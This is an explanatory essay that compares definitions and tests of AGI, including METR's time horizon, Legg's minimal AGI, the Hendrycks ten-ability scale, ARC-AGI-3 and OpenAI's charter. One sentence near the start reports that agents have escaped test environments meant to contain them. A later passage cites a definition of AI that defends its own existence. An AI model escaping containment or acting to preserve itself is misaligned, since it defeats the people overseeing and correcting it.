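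That conclusion is reasonable for Ramp's customers. But total AI use was growing, so work by independent agents could have increased even as its share fell. As with Claude Code, people may also be asking less of their agents than the agents can do. Agents have also escaped test environments that were meant to contain them, which is evidence of ability but not of reliability on assigned work.

### METR's time horizon

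METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in human working time. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, in March 2025. METR had skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long they took. It then gave the same tasks to AI agents and recorded how often they succeeded. Agents usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fitted a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

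p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- p(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task.
- t is the time a skilled person takes over that task.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.
- b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 80%. In METR's original results, it was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a slope b of about 0.86. With that slope, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have the following horizons at other success rates.

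| Success rate | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours |
| 90% | 47 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The bottom row relies on extending the curve further than the evidence supports, but it shows why a long horizon doesn't make an agent safe to leave alone. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works on it. An agent might finish a 10-hour task in 20 minutes, or work all night on something a person could do in a morning.

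Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that ran the first Project Vend shop, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an uncertainty range from 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Models have improved considerably since then.

METR cautions that its tasks are tidier than most real work. They usually have a clear goal and a result that a computer can score, and they rarely involve other people or mistakes that can't be undone. In the original study, models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. In a 2025 follow-up, METR gave 18 tasks from real software projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the work METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood, because of gaps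 in areas such as documentation and testing.

The time horizon is good evidence of growing ability at well-defined work. Running a café for a month is different because the manager has to notice what needs doing and deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. A model could have a time horizon of many days and still fail at this, for example by never resuming pastry sales.

### Tests of computer and office work

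Controlled tests of office skills give higher and more precise scores than the shop trials. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers office automation. Newer models do better. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1 and 51.4% on AutomationBench, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The two OSWorld scores come from different versions of the test, so the difference may not be entirely due to progress.

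The lower scores on AutomationBench suggest that office work takes more than being able to use a program. In November, the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities, on real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

An agent that scores 89.3% on a benchmark still leaves about one task in nine unfinished or wrong. In an office, someone has to notice those failures, so unless the agent can detect them itself, a person still has to check every task.

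## Matching a typical person: Shane Legg's "Minimal AGI"

The trials in shops and offices test whether people can leave an AI unsupervised. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, instead asks whether an AI still fails at mental tasks that ordinary people can manage. He calls an AI with no such failures "minimal AGI."

### From minimal AGI to superintelligence

Legg explains his scale to the podcast host Hannah Fry in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). A minimal AGI can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do." Legg says that an AI below that level would fail at things we expect people to be able to do, so it would feel as though we hadn't reached AGI yet. If the bar were much higher, many people would fail to meet it, and he takes it for granted that people have general intelligence.

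Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new theories in physics, symphonies and great literature. Legg separates it from minimal AGI because people could build a machine with ordinary abilities without knowing how to build one with extraordinary abilities.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes beyond what any human can do. Legg told Fry that every definition of it he had come up with had significant problems. *From AGI to ASI*, which he co-wrote the following year, gives a rough definition in which an ASI would have to outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem, and do it perhaps ten times as fast. The experts could use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in theory match any ASI by building one and giving it the problem.

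### Legg's test

Legg would start by testing an AI on a large set of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, with known typical human performance. An AI that failed any of them would not be a minimal AGI. If it passed them all, a team of people would spend a month or more looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. They could look inside the system and try whatever they liked. If they found nothing, Legg would accept that the AI was a minimal AGI for most practical purposes, because its remaining failures would be so hard to find.

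The team's search makes the test much harder to game, because a company can train its AI on known kinds of task but can't prepare for everything a determined team might try. In December 2025, Legg could already name some weaknesses to test. AI systems spoke about 150 languages but were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as people do in a new job. They were also unreliable at judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away, and at counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis also listed continual learning as a gap, along with memory and consistency, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

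Ruling out an AI for a single failure is stricter than it sounds. Suppose the test has 1,000 tasks, and 99% of adults can do each one. If success at each task were independent of success at the others, only about one adult in 23,000 would pass them all (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.004%). Abilities tend to go together, so the real figure would be higher, but plenty of people get lost easily or can't remember faces, and hardly anyone is typical at everything. Legg's test could therefore exclude many of the people whose intelligence he wanted his definition to recognize.

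Morris and colleagues avoid this problem in *Levels of AGI*. They expect that an AGI would have to pass a very high percentage of tasks, but probably not 100%, because individual people don't perform consistently across all tasks either.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another paper that Legg co-wrote, proposes a more forgiving method. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare an AI's overall score in each with the scores of a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. Burnell and colleagues think an AI above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. But each score combines many tasks, so an AI could beat the median for perception and still misjudge the size of a car. The paper also reports large gaps in the available tests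 of learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (understanding and controlling one's own thinking).

### Less ability or less breadth

Legg's definition is "minimal" in how good an AI has to be. The AI doesn't have to be better than an ordinary person at anything, but it has to be as good as one at practically every kind of mental task. A definition based on resilient independence can require far less breadth, perhaps three kinds of goal out of ten, but the AI has to achieve them for a long time without rescue. Legg objects to Mustafa Suleyman's money-making test because it doesn't require breadth. He told Fry that a trading program might make the money and be unable to do anything else.

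An agent could have resilient independence and still fail Legg's test. It might run a mail-order business, keep the accounts of several sports clubs and arrange repairs for a landlord, working unsupervised for a year through a postal strike, an attempted fraud and some bookkeeping errors of its own. But suppose it couldn't follow the plot of a film or tell which of two cars in a photograph is bigger, and asked for written descriptions and measurements instead. It would fail the test because a typical person can do both of these tasks.

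An AI could pass Legg's test and still be unable to work for a month without help. It might match ordinary adults at every task the testers think of, including learning a new job over two weeks, but keep notes that gradually come to contradict one another. Every three weeks or so, an engineer would have to sort them out before the AI could continue. The testers would miss this problem if none of their tasks lasted that long.

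A defender of Legg could reply that people typically stay coherent for a month, so this AI doesn't meet his definition even though it passed his test. That seems right, and it means the two thresholds overlap more than they first appear. Most adults can do some kinds of work for months without anyone rescuing them. So if Legg's definition covers every cognitive task adults typically do, however long it takes, an AI that met it should also have resilient independence, at least in work that doesn't need a body.

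### Levels of performance

Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, which grades systems by how well they perform and how broad they are. It has five levels of performance above Level 0, which involves no AI.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
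| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in earlier versions.

A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. The September 2025 version still lists no system as "Competent AGI," but its examples of general systems date from 2023, so the list is little evidence about current ones. Morris and colleagues think "Competent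 AGI" best matches many existing definitions, including Legg's. They place OpenAI's definition, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, two levels higher, at "Exceptional AGI."

The ratings depend on what a system can do, whether or not it is deployed, since laws or ethical concerns might keep a capable system out of use. Testers can also check for dangerous abilities, such as advanced biochemistry, in a sealed-off environment without releasing the system. Legg made a similar distinction at a 2024 conference, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). He said AGI might arrive soon but would take much longer to put into practical use because costs had to fall and robotics had to mature.

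A system's abilities may still depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. In practice it may only be Competent, because most users don't know how to write the instructions that produce its best work. For this reason, Morris and colleagues want tests to resemble real use. A rating based on potential therefore has to specify how much skilled help the system gets during the test.

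### A typical person or a skilled one

For every level above Emerging, Morris and colleagues compare an AI only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, for example, the comparison group is adults who are literate and fluent in English.

Suppose a town has 100 adults, 20 of whom can read Spanish, and an AI translates a Spanish letter better than six of those 20. It also beats the 80 who can't read the letter, so it outperforms 86 of the 100 and is much better than the typical adult. But among those who can read Spanish, it is only at the 30th percentile, too low for a Competent rating. Legg's test would probably leave the task out, because people in this town typically can't translate Spanish.

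The choice of comparison group matters most for specialist work, such as tax law, and makes little difference for skills that nearly everyone has, such as following a conversation.

*From AGI to ASI* blurs this distinction by defining AGI as median human-level ability on most cognitive tasks and treating this as equivalent to "Competent AGI," which requires the median *skilled* adult's ability. Burnell and colleagues use another group, adults with a secondary education. Legg co-wrote all three papers, so his own work doesn't define the typical person consistently.

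### Should most people pass?

The case for a typical-person standard is that people are our usual example of general intelligence, so a definition that most of them would fail seems to measure something else. Requiring an AI to do anything that any human can do goes far beyond ordinary human ability, because it demands Einstein's physics and Mozart's music from the same system. Individual people are also far below "human level" in this sense, which someone who hears the term applied to AI may not realize.

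The main reply is that AGI matters because it could do things most people can't, such as make major scientific discoveries or design new weapons. For years, many of the hopes and warnings about AGI concerned machines with these abilities. If the term now means something more modest, people who remember those warnings may misunderstand it. Todd similarly finds it uninteresting that an AI can beat randomly selected people, because employers hire specialists for most jobs.

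Legg partly agrees. He told Fry that minimal AGI wouldn't necessarily revolutionize the world, because the typical person won't come up with the successor to quantum theory. He sees minimal AGI as the point in history when machines join a similar category to humans.

But a machine that only just met Legg's definition would not resemble a typical person. *From AGI to ASI* expects the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks because AI abilities are so uneven. By the time an AI matched ordinary people in its weakest areas, it would probably be far ahead of them in others. Its owners could also copy it, with everything it had learned, as many times as their computers allowed. Although one more person of average ability makes little difference to an economy, a million copies of an AI that never slept and could also prove theorems might have an enormous effect.

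This weakens the objection that a typical-person standard is too low to matter. An AI that meets the standard may still be unable to make great discoveries, so it's useful to have a separate name for one that can. Legg already calls such an AI "full AGI."

### Did Legg move the goalposts?

Legg wrote on social media that AGI meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and that it wasn't far off. He added that some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it. Gary Marcus replied in 2023 that Legg himself had quietly moved the bar to make AGI easier to achieve, and compared the change to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

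Marcus pointed to his own definition from about 18 months earlier, which required human-level resourcefulness and reliability. He had asked Legg about it at the time and recalled no controversy. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, with five criteria. Ordinary untrained people could meet only three of them. Marcus took this as evidence that people had expected AGI to do more than beat the average person.

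Marcus's strongest argument is about reliability. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator just because it was better than the average human. He thinks an AGI should do what people ask when it can, decline when it can't, and know which tasks it can do.

That is a sensible standard for a product, but a person who can't multiply long numbers in their head is still generally intelligent. Legg's standard is also stricter about reliability than Marcus suggests. Marcus complained that chatbots made things up when asked for a biography. People can typically summarize a page about someone's life without inventing facts, so a chatbot that couldn't would not meet Legg's definition.

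The same is true of most of Marcus's other examples of what AI couldn't do in 2023, such as coping with unusual situations on the road, answering questions about a new film and learning a game from brief instructions. Typical people can do all of these. The AI of the time therefore fell short of both men's definitions, and much of their disagreement was about how soon it would improve. Marcus also restated Legg's standard as beating most untrained people "most of the time," which is much weaker than Legg's requirement of "virtually all" tasks.

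Marcus also warned that doing well on benchmarks proves little, because the answers may be in an AI's training data. Legg's test, which he described to Fry two years after Marcus wrote, partly addresses this objection by including a search for failures.

Legg told Fry that he had proposed "AGI" as the name of a field of study, and that perhaps he should have defined it when people began asking when AGI would arrive. Because there was no agreed definition, it is hard to show that he changed the standard for AGI. The lack of one also weakens his own suggestion that skeptics had raised it.

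Marcus worried that a lower standard would let big technology companies declare victory too early. Legg hasn't used his definition that way. In September 2026 he said it was premature to announce AGI, despite claims by executives at Nvidia and OpenAI, and kept his forecast of a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*).

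Marcus's standard now looks higher than the one he defended in 2023. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), he endorses Hassabis's definition of AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities, including the ability to devise something like general relativity or invent a new genre of art, neither of which an ordinary person could do. Hassabis's standard is close to what Legg calls full AGI, except that Hassabis would also like the system to match elite athletes.

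## Matching the full range of human abilities

Legg lets testers decide which mental tasks an AI should face. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult." It instead scores AIs from 0% to 100% on ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory.

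### Ten abilities

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and scores on some tests are especially closely related. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits can usually repeat a long list of words. Over more than a century, psychologists have used a statistical method called factor analysis to group related tests, and they treat each group as a broad ability. Most major intelligence tests now follow the resulting scheme, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. McGrew's version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. Each of the remaining ten is worth 10 points.

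| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out whether a shopper knows that the chips in a can are moldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
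| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a story from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat shape won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
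| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability is scored in several parts. The points for on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, are two for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adaptation, which means working out a hidden rule from simple feedback. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation. A person grades the AI using the best tests available at the time, so a company can't raise the score just by training on one fixed set of questions. But two graders may give the same AI different scores.

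These scores are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no official score for a newer model seems to exist. Todd expected GPT-5.4 in a harness to beat GPT-5, especially on memory, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-5.4. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the missing abilities by whether they need routine engineering, a breakthrough like the first reasoning models of 2024, or a change as big as the one that made modern language models possible. According to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다*, the researchers thought only long-term memory storage needed a breakthrough and routine work could fix the rest.

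The standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, Iran's Guardian Council, the poses of Greek statues and a calculus integral, and few graduates could answer them all. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the test, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Most people Legg would count as generally intelligent would therefore fall short of AGI on this scale.

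It is also uncertain how well tests designed for people work on machines. Aguilera Briones credits the approach with drawing on a century of test construction, but points out that researchers are making new, discretionary choices about how to adapt and weight the tests for AI and what counts as passing. Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a few short tests because human abilities are correlated. An AI's abilities may not be, so one that can reverse a list of numbers may be unable to keep track of a conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to catch AIs that have trained on the answers, but this only partly solves the problem, since an AI's ability may be real but much narrower than the human one.

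### The averaging problem

An AI that is perfect at nine of the ten abilities but can't form lasting memories would score 90%, which sounds very close to AGI, even though it would have to relearn its job every day. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the ordinary average with ones that penalize weaknesses more. They all come from one formula for the generalized mean of *n* scores:

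M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for ten abilities is the tenth root of the product of the scores, so a single zero makes the result zero. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the weakest score. Fourati prefers to average M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

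The table shows these methods applied to the AI without lasting memory, to an imaginary AI that scores 60% on everything, and to the two GPT models.

| Method | Nine perfect, one zero | 60% on all ten | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90 | 60 | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean, with Fourati's floor | 25 | 60 | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean, with the floor | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's combined measure | 38 | 60 | 7 | 24 |

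Fourati's ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point above Hendrycks and colleagues' own total. The geometric means, 25 and 16, are also odd, because both systems have a zero among their scores, which should make their geometric means zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. If that number were a million times smaller, the same GPT-5 results would give a geometric mean of about 4 instead of 16.

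The stricter averages give more weight to improvements in a system's weakest abilities. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. The ordinary average would rise by only three points, but the geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

Fourati argues that abilities depend on one another and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, are closer to its combined score of 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another.

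A deaf person might score zero for auditory processing and very well on most other abilities. A true geometric mean would give that person an overall score of zero, yet deaf people are obviously generally intelligent. Losing all ability to form memories is far more disabling, but either loss lowers the ordinary average by about 10 points and reduces the geometric mean to zero. No formula that treats the ten abilities alike can distinguish the two cases. A better rule would set a separate minimum for each ability, but someone would first have to decide which abilities a general intelligence needs.

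*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) weights abilities differently. It gives half the generality score to the average of several cognitive abilities and the other half to sensing and movement. An AI with perfect reasoning and no ability to sense or move would score 50%. It could score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' method, and the difference comes entirely from the decision whether to count physical abilities.

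The choice of average doesn't affect the definition itself, because if no ability can score above 100%, all these methods give 100% only to an AI with full marks on everything. The choice matters when people measure progress or accept a lower score. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's authors, gave a 50% chance that a model would reach 95% by the end of 2028, according to ZDNet Korea. An AI could reach 95% on the ordinary average with only half marks for long-term memory.

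Graders also have to decide whether workarounds count. A model can make up for poor long-term memory by rereading a long record of past conversations, and for unreliable recall by searching the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions." They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and won't scale to jobs that take weeks, and that searching for facts is no substitute for learning from experience. Still, people use diaries, and it seems unfair to fail an AI whose notes work just as well as a memory. The shop agents' notes clearly didn't work that well, since one agent kept reordering things it had already bought.

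### Every ability people have

Hassabis sets a far higher standard. In Kantrowitz's *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, an interview at Davos in early 2026, he said an AGI should have all human cognitive capabilities, "and I mean all." He distinguishes solving a problem from thinking of an important new one, so the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't meet his standard, because people had posed the problem. He made the same distinction earlier, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, when he asked whether an AI that plays Go like a champion could have invented the game.

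Kantrowitz suggested that a system with all these abilities would be superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, arguing that Einstein and Feynman came up with new theories using ordinary human brains, so doing the same can't be beyond human intelligence. He would reserve "superintelligence" for things no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

That reply is right about superintelligence, but it doesn't show that Hassabis's standard is human-level in the usual sense. The standard treats the best work of a few people as a measure of what the human brain can do, then requires one machine to match all of it. If we credit the human brain with what different people have achieved after different lives, it would be fairer to credit an AI design with everything that differently trained versions of it can do. Hassabis's standard describes the upper limit of human achievement, and an AI could fall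 well short of it while being more capable than nearly everyone.

Hassabis also proposed a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Testers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him saying that "today's systems clearly would not be capable of doing that."

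If an AI trained only on data up to 1911 came up with general relativity, that would be strong evidence of scientific creativity, since it couldn't have read the answer. But the test would be difficult to run fairly. A single later textbook in the training data could give the theory away, and so could a leading question from a tester who knew the answer. Data up to 1911 would also include some of Einstein's own clues. By 1907 he had already proposed that a person in a small closed room couldn't tell gravity from acceleration, and mathematicians had worked out much of the geometry he needed.

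An AI's failure on this test would show very little. The AI would have far less text to learn from than modern systems do, so it might fail for lack of data, even if the same design could make great discoveries when trained on modern data. Almost every physicist of the time also failed, with the same journals available, and Einstein needed help with the geometry from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. Passing a test that nearly everyone would fail can be a sign of genius, but failing it doesn't show that an AI is less general than a person.

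### Learning as efficiently as people

Chollet's alternative judges a system by how efficiently it learns rather than how much it already knows. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well, but one learned it in ten hands and the other needed ten million. Chollet would call the first more intelligent. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with Mike Knoop, defines AGI as a system that can learn everything people can, as efficiently as they do.

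The foundation's ARC-AGI tests focus on things that people learn easily and AI doesn't. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest test, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. The games require no language or specialist knowledge, only a basic understanding of the world.

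An AI's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human standard is the second-best of ten first-time players. For each level, testers divide that player's number of actions by the AI's and square the result. If the player needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 scores 25%, and one that needed 100 scores 1%. An AI gets no bonus for beating the player, and later levels count for more.

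When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the highest score among leading models was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter," keeps the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels when it could keep its reasoning.

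The standard harness is better for comparing models, because they all work under the same conditions. For comparing models with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, since the human players didn't have to forget their reasoning after each move, and the adapter contains no solutions to the games. This argument doesn't extend to hand-written help with particular games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness built for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

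Astra's other results suggest that memory had been the main obstacle. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, "none," far more than it scored with the standard harness at the highest setting.

Newer models have done about as well. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the newer models were probably tested with that harness too. Smaller models still perform unevenly. Inkling 2 Small got 81.7% on the older, static ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but only 2.55% on the interactive games.

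ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who finished the level. When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that people have solved every game, not that each person can solve them all. Astra is therefore well beyond a typical person at this test.

Whether Astra also learns as efficiently as a person depends on how one measures efficiency. ARC Prize counts actions in the game, and by that measure Astra has passed human level. The count leaves out everything the model learned in training, as well as the cost of running it. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000 and covered fewer than all 135 games, so the average cost was more than about $139 a game, compared with roughly $13 plus a $5 bonus for a human player. The price of computing may fall quickly,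 though, and it would be strange for a lower price alone to make a system an AGI.

ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI, and repeated the warning after Astra's result. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action always has the same effect. Chollet's definition covers any skill a person can learn, so even a perfect score on 135 small games would demonstrate only a sample of those skills. The result is still significant because the foundation had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could solve the games, and that expectation proved wrong within six months.

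### Ten tasks and a bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, replaces abstract scores with a list of ten things an AI should be able to do. In December 2024, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet Marcus that AI would manage at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if Brundage is right, and Brundage will give $20,000 if he is wrong, so the bet makes financial sense for Brundage only if he is more than about 91% sure of winning.

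| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; understand a new novel beyond its literal text; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

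The grouping follows Marcus and Brundage's count of four ordinary tasks, two expert tasks and four at the limits of human ability. An AI that did everything in the first two groups would complete only six tasks, so Brundage also needs at least two from the third group. One commenter on the bet objected that hardly anyone can write a prize-winning book, and that three of the tasks come close to superintelligence. The same objection applies to Hassabis's standard, though the bet is more lenient because it allows an AI to fail two tasks.

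The bet's rules exclude ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring for each task, up to about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage dropped physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. A panel of judges will decide whether the AI has succeeded.

*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), published the day the model came out, said that as far as Marcus knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks. He hadn't had early access to the model. Its ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that it may be able to learn new video games, though commercial games are far more complicated. OpenAI's agents have also written a major proof in a form that a computer can check. The bet requires a system to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into such a form without a single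 failure, but that no longer looks remote.

### Whether these standards require independence

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately separate AGI from independence. They define a "Self-Sustaining AI" as one that can "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence," and say that this and related kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. Their AGI test consists mostly of short tasks that a person sets and grades. An AI that couldn't plan or adapt at all would directly lose only two points out of 100, though the weakness might also lower its score elsewhere.

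A system could therefore get full marks and still need constant supervision. For example, an AI might remember yesterday's conversations, reason well and pass every test, but believe any email sent in its boss's name, so its owner would have to read all its mail. None of the ten abilities specifically covers resistance to fraud, and a person who passed the same tests might have this weakness too. The research firm Forrester classified Astra as an early form of competent AGI while still assuming close supervision, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*.

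ARC-AGI-3 tests one part of independence well, because the AI has to find a goal and correct its own mistakes without being told what to do. But the test takes place in a closed world where the rules never change and nobody tries to cheat the AI. Three of the Marcus–Brundage tasks, the books, screenplays and scientific discoveries, require "little or no human involvement." The rules for the other seven don't specify how much help an AI may have. Passing even those three would be weak evidence of resilience, because a novelist can work unsupervised for years without facing anything like a burst pipe or a dishonest supplier.

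Like Legg's, Hassabis's definition implies independence, because people can look after their own affairs for years. He gives the example of someone who spends four years on a degree to get a better job ten years later. He also wants AGI to behave consistently across all cognitive tasks. But the 1911 test wouldn't show whether an AI had that independence, because the AI might still discover general relativity with a physicist beside it throughout, restarting it whenever it got stuck.

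## Doing most paid work, and the AGI claims of September 2026

Hassabis's definition only implies independence, but OpenAI's charter requires it, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." An AI that did excellent work only while an expert watched over it wouldn't qualify, and neither would a robot taxi, which needs no driver but can do only one job.

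The definition doesn't mention coping with trouble, but most jobs involve some, so an AI that met the definition would also need to be quite resilient. Such an AI would be more capable than any single person, because nobody is better than other workers at most kinds of paid work. The plural "systems" leaves it unclear whether one AI has to do everything or a collection of specialized AIs would count.

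### What "most" could mean

The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most" work, and the choice of measure can determine whether an AI qualifies as AGI. In a hypothetical town of 100 workers, 20 engineers earn $150,000 each, and 25 clerks and 55 builders earn $40,000 each. An AI outperforms people at 90% of the engineers' tasks, all of the clerks' and none of the builders'. Every task takes the same time, and each worker's pay is spread evenly over their tasks.

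| What "most" counts | AI's share of all work | AI's share without the builders |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 43% | 96% |
| Whole jobs | 25% | 56% |
| Wages | 60% | 93% |

This AI meets the definition on every measure if physical work is excluded, but only when "most" is measured by wages if physical work is included. The figures for tasks and jobs differ because the AI can do nearly all of the engineers' work but can't replace any of them.

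Counting wages also requires a fixed date, because pay for a kind of work tends to fall once a machine can do it cheaply. An AI that took over the clerks' work might push their pay down so far that the work no longer made up much of total wages.

People also misremember the definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as performing *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people, a far higher threshold than "most."

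### Single tasks

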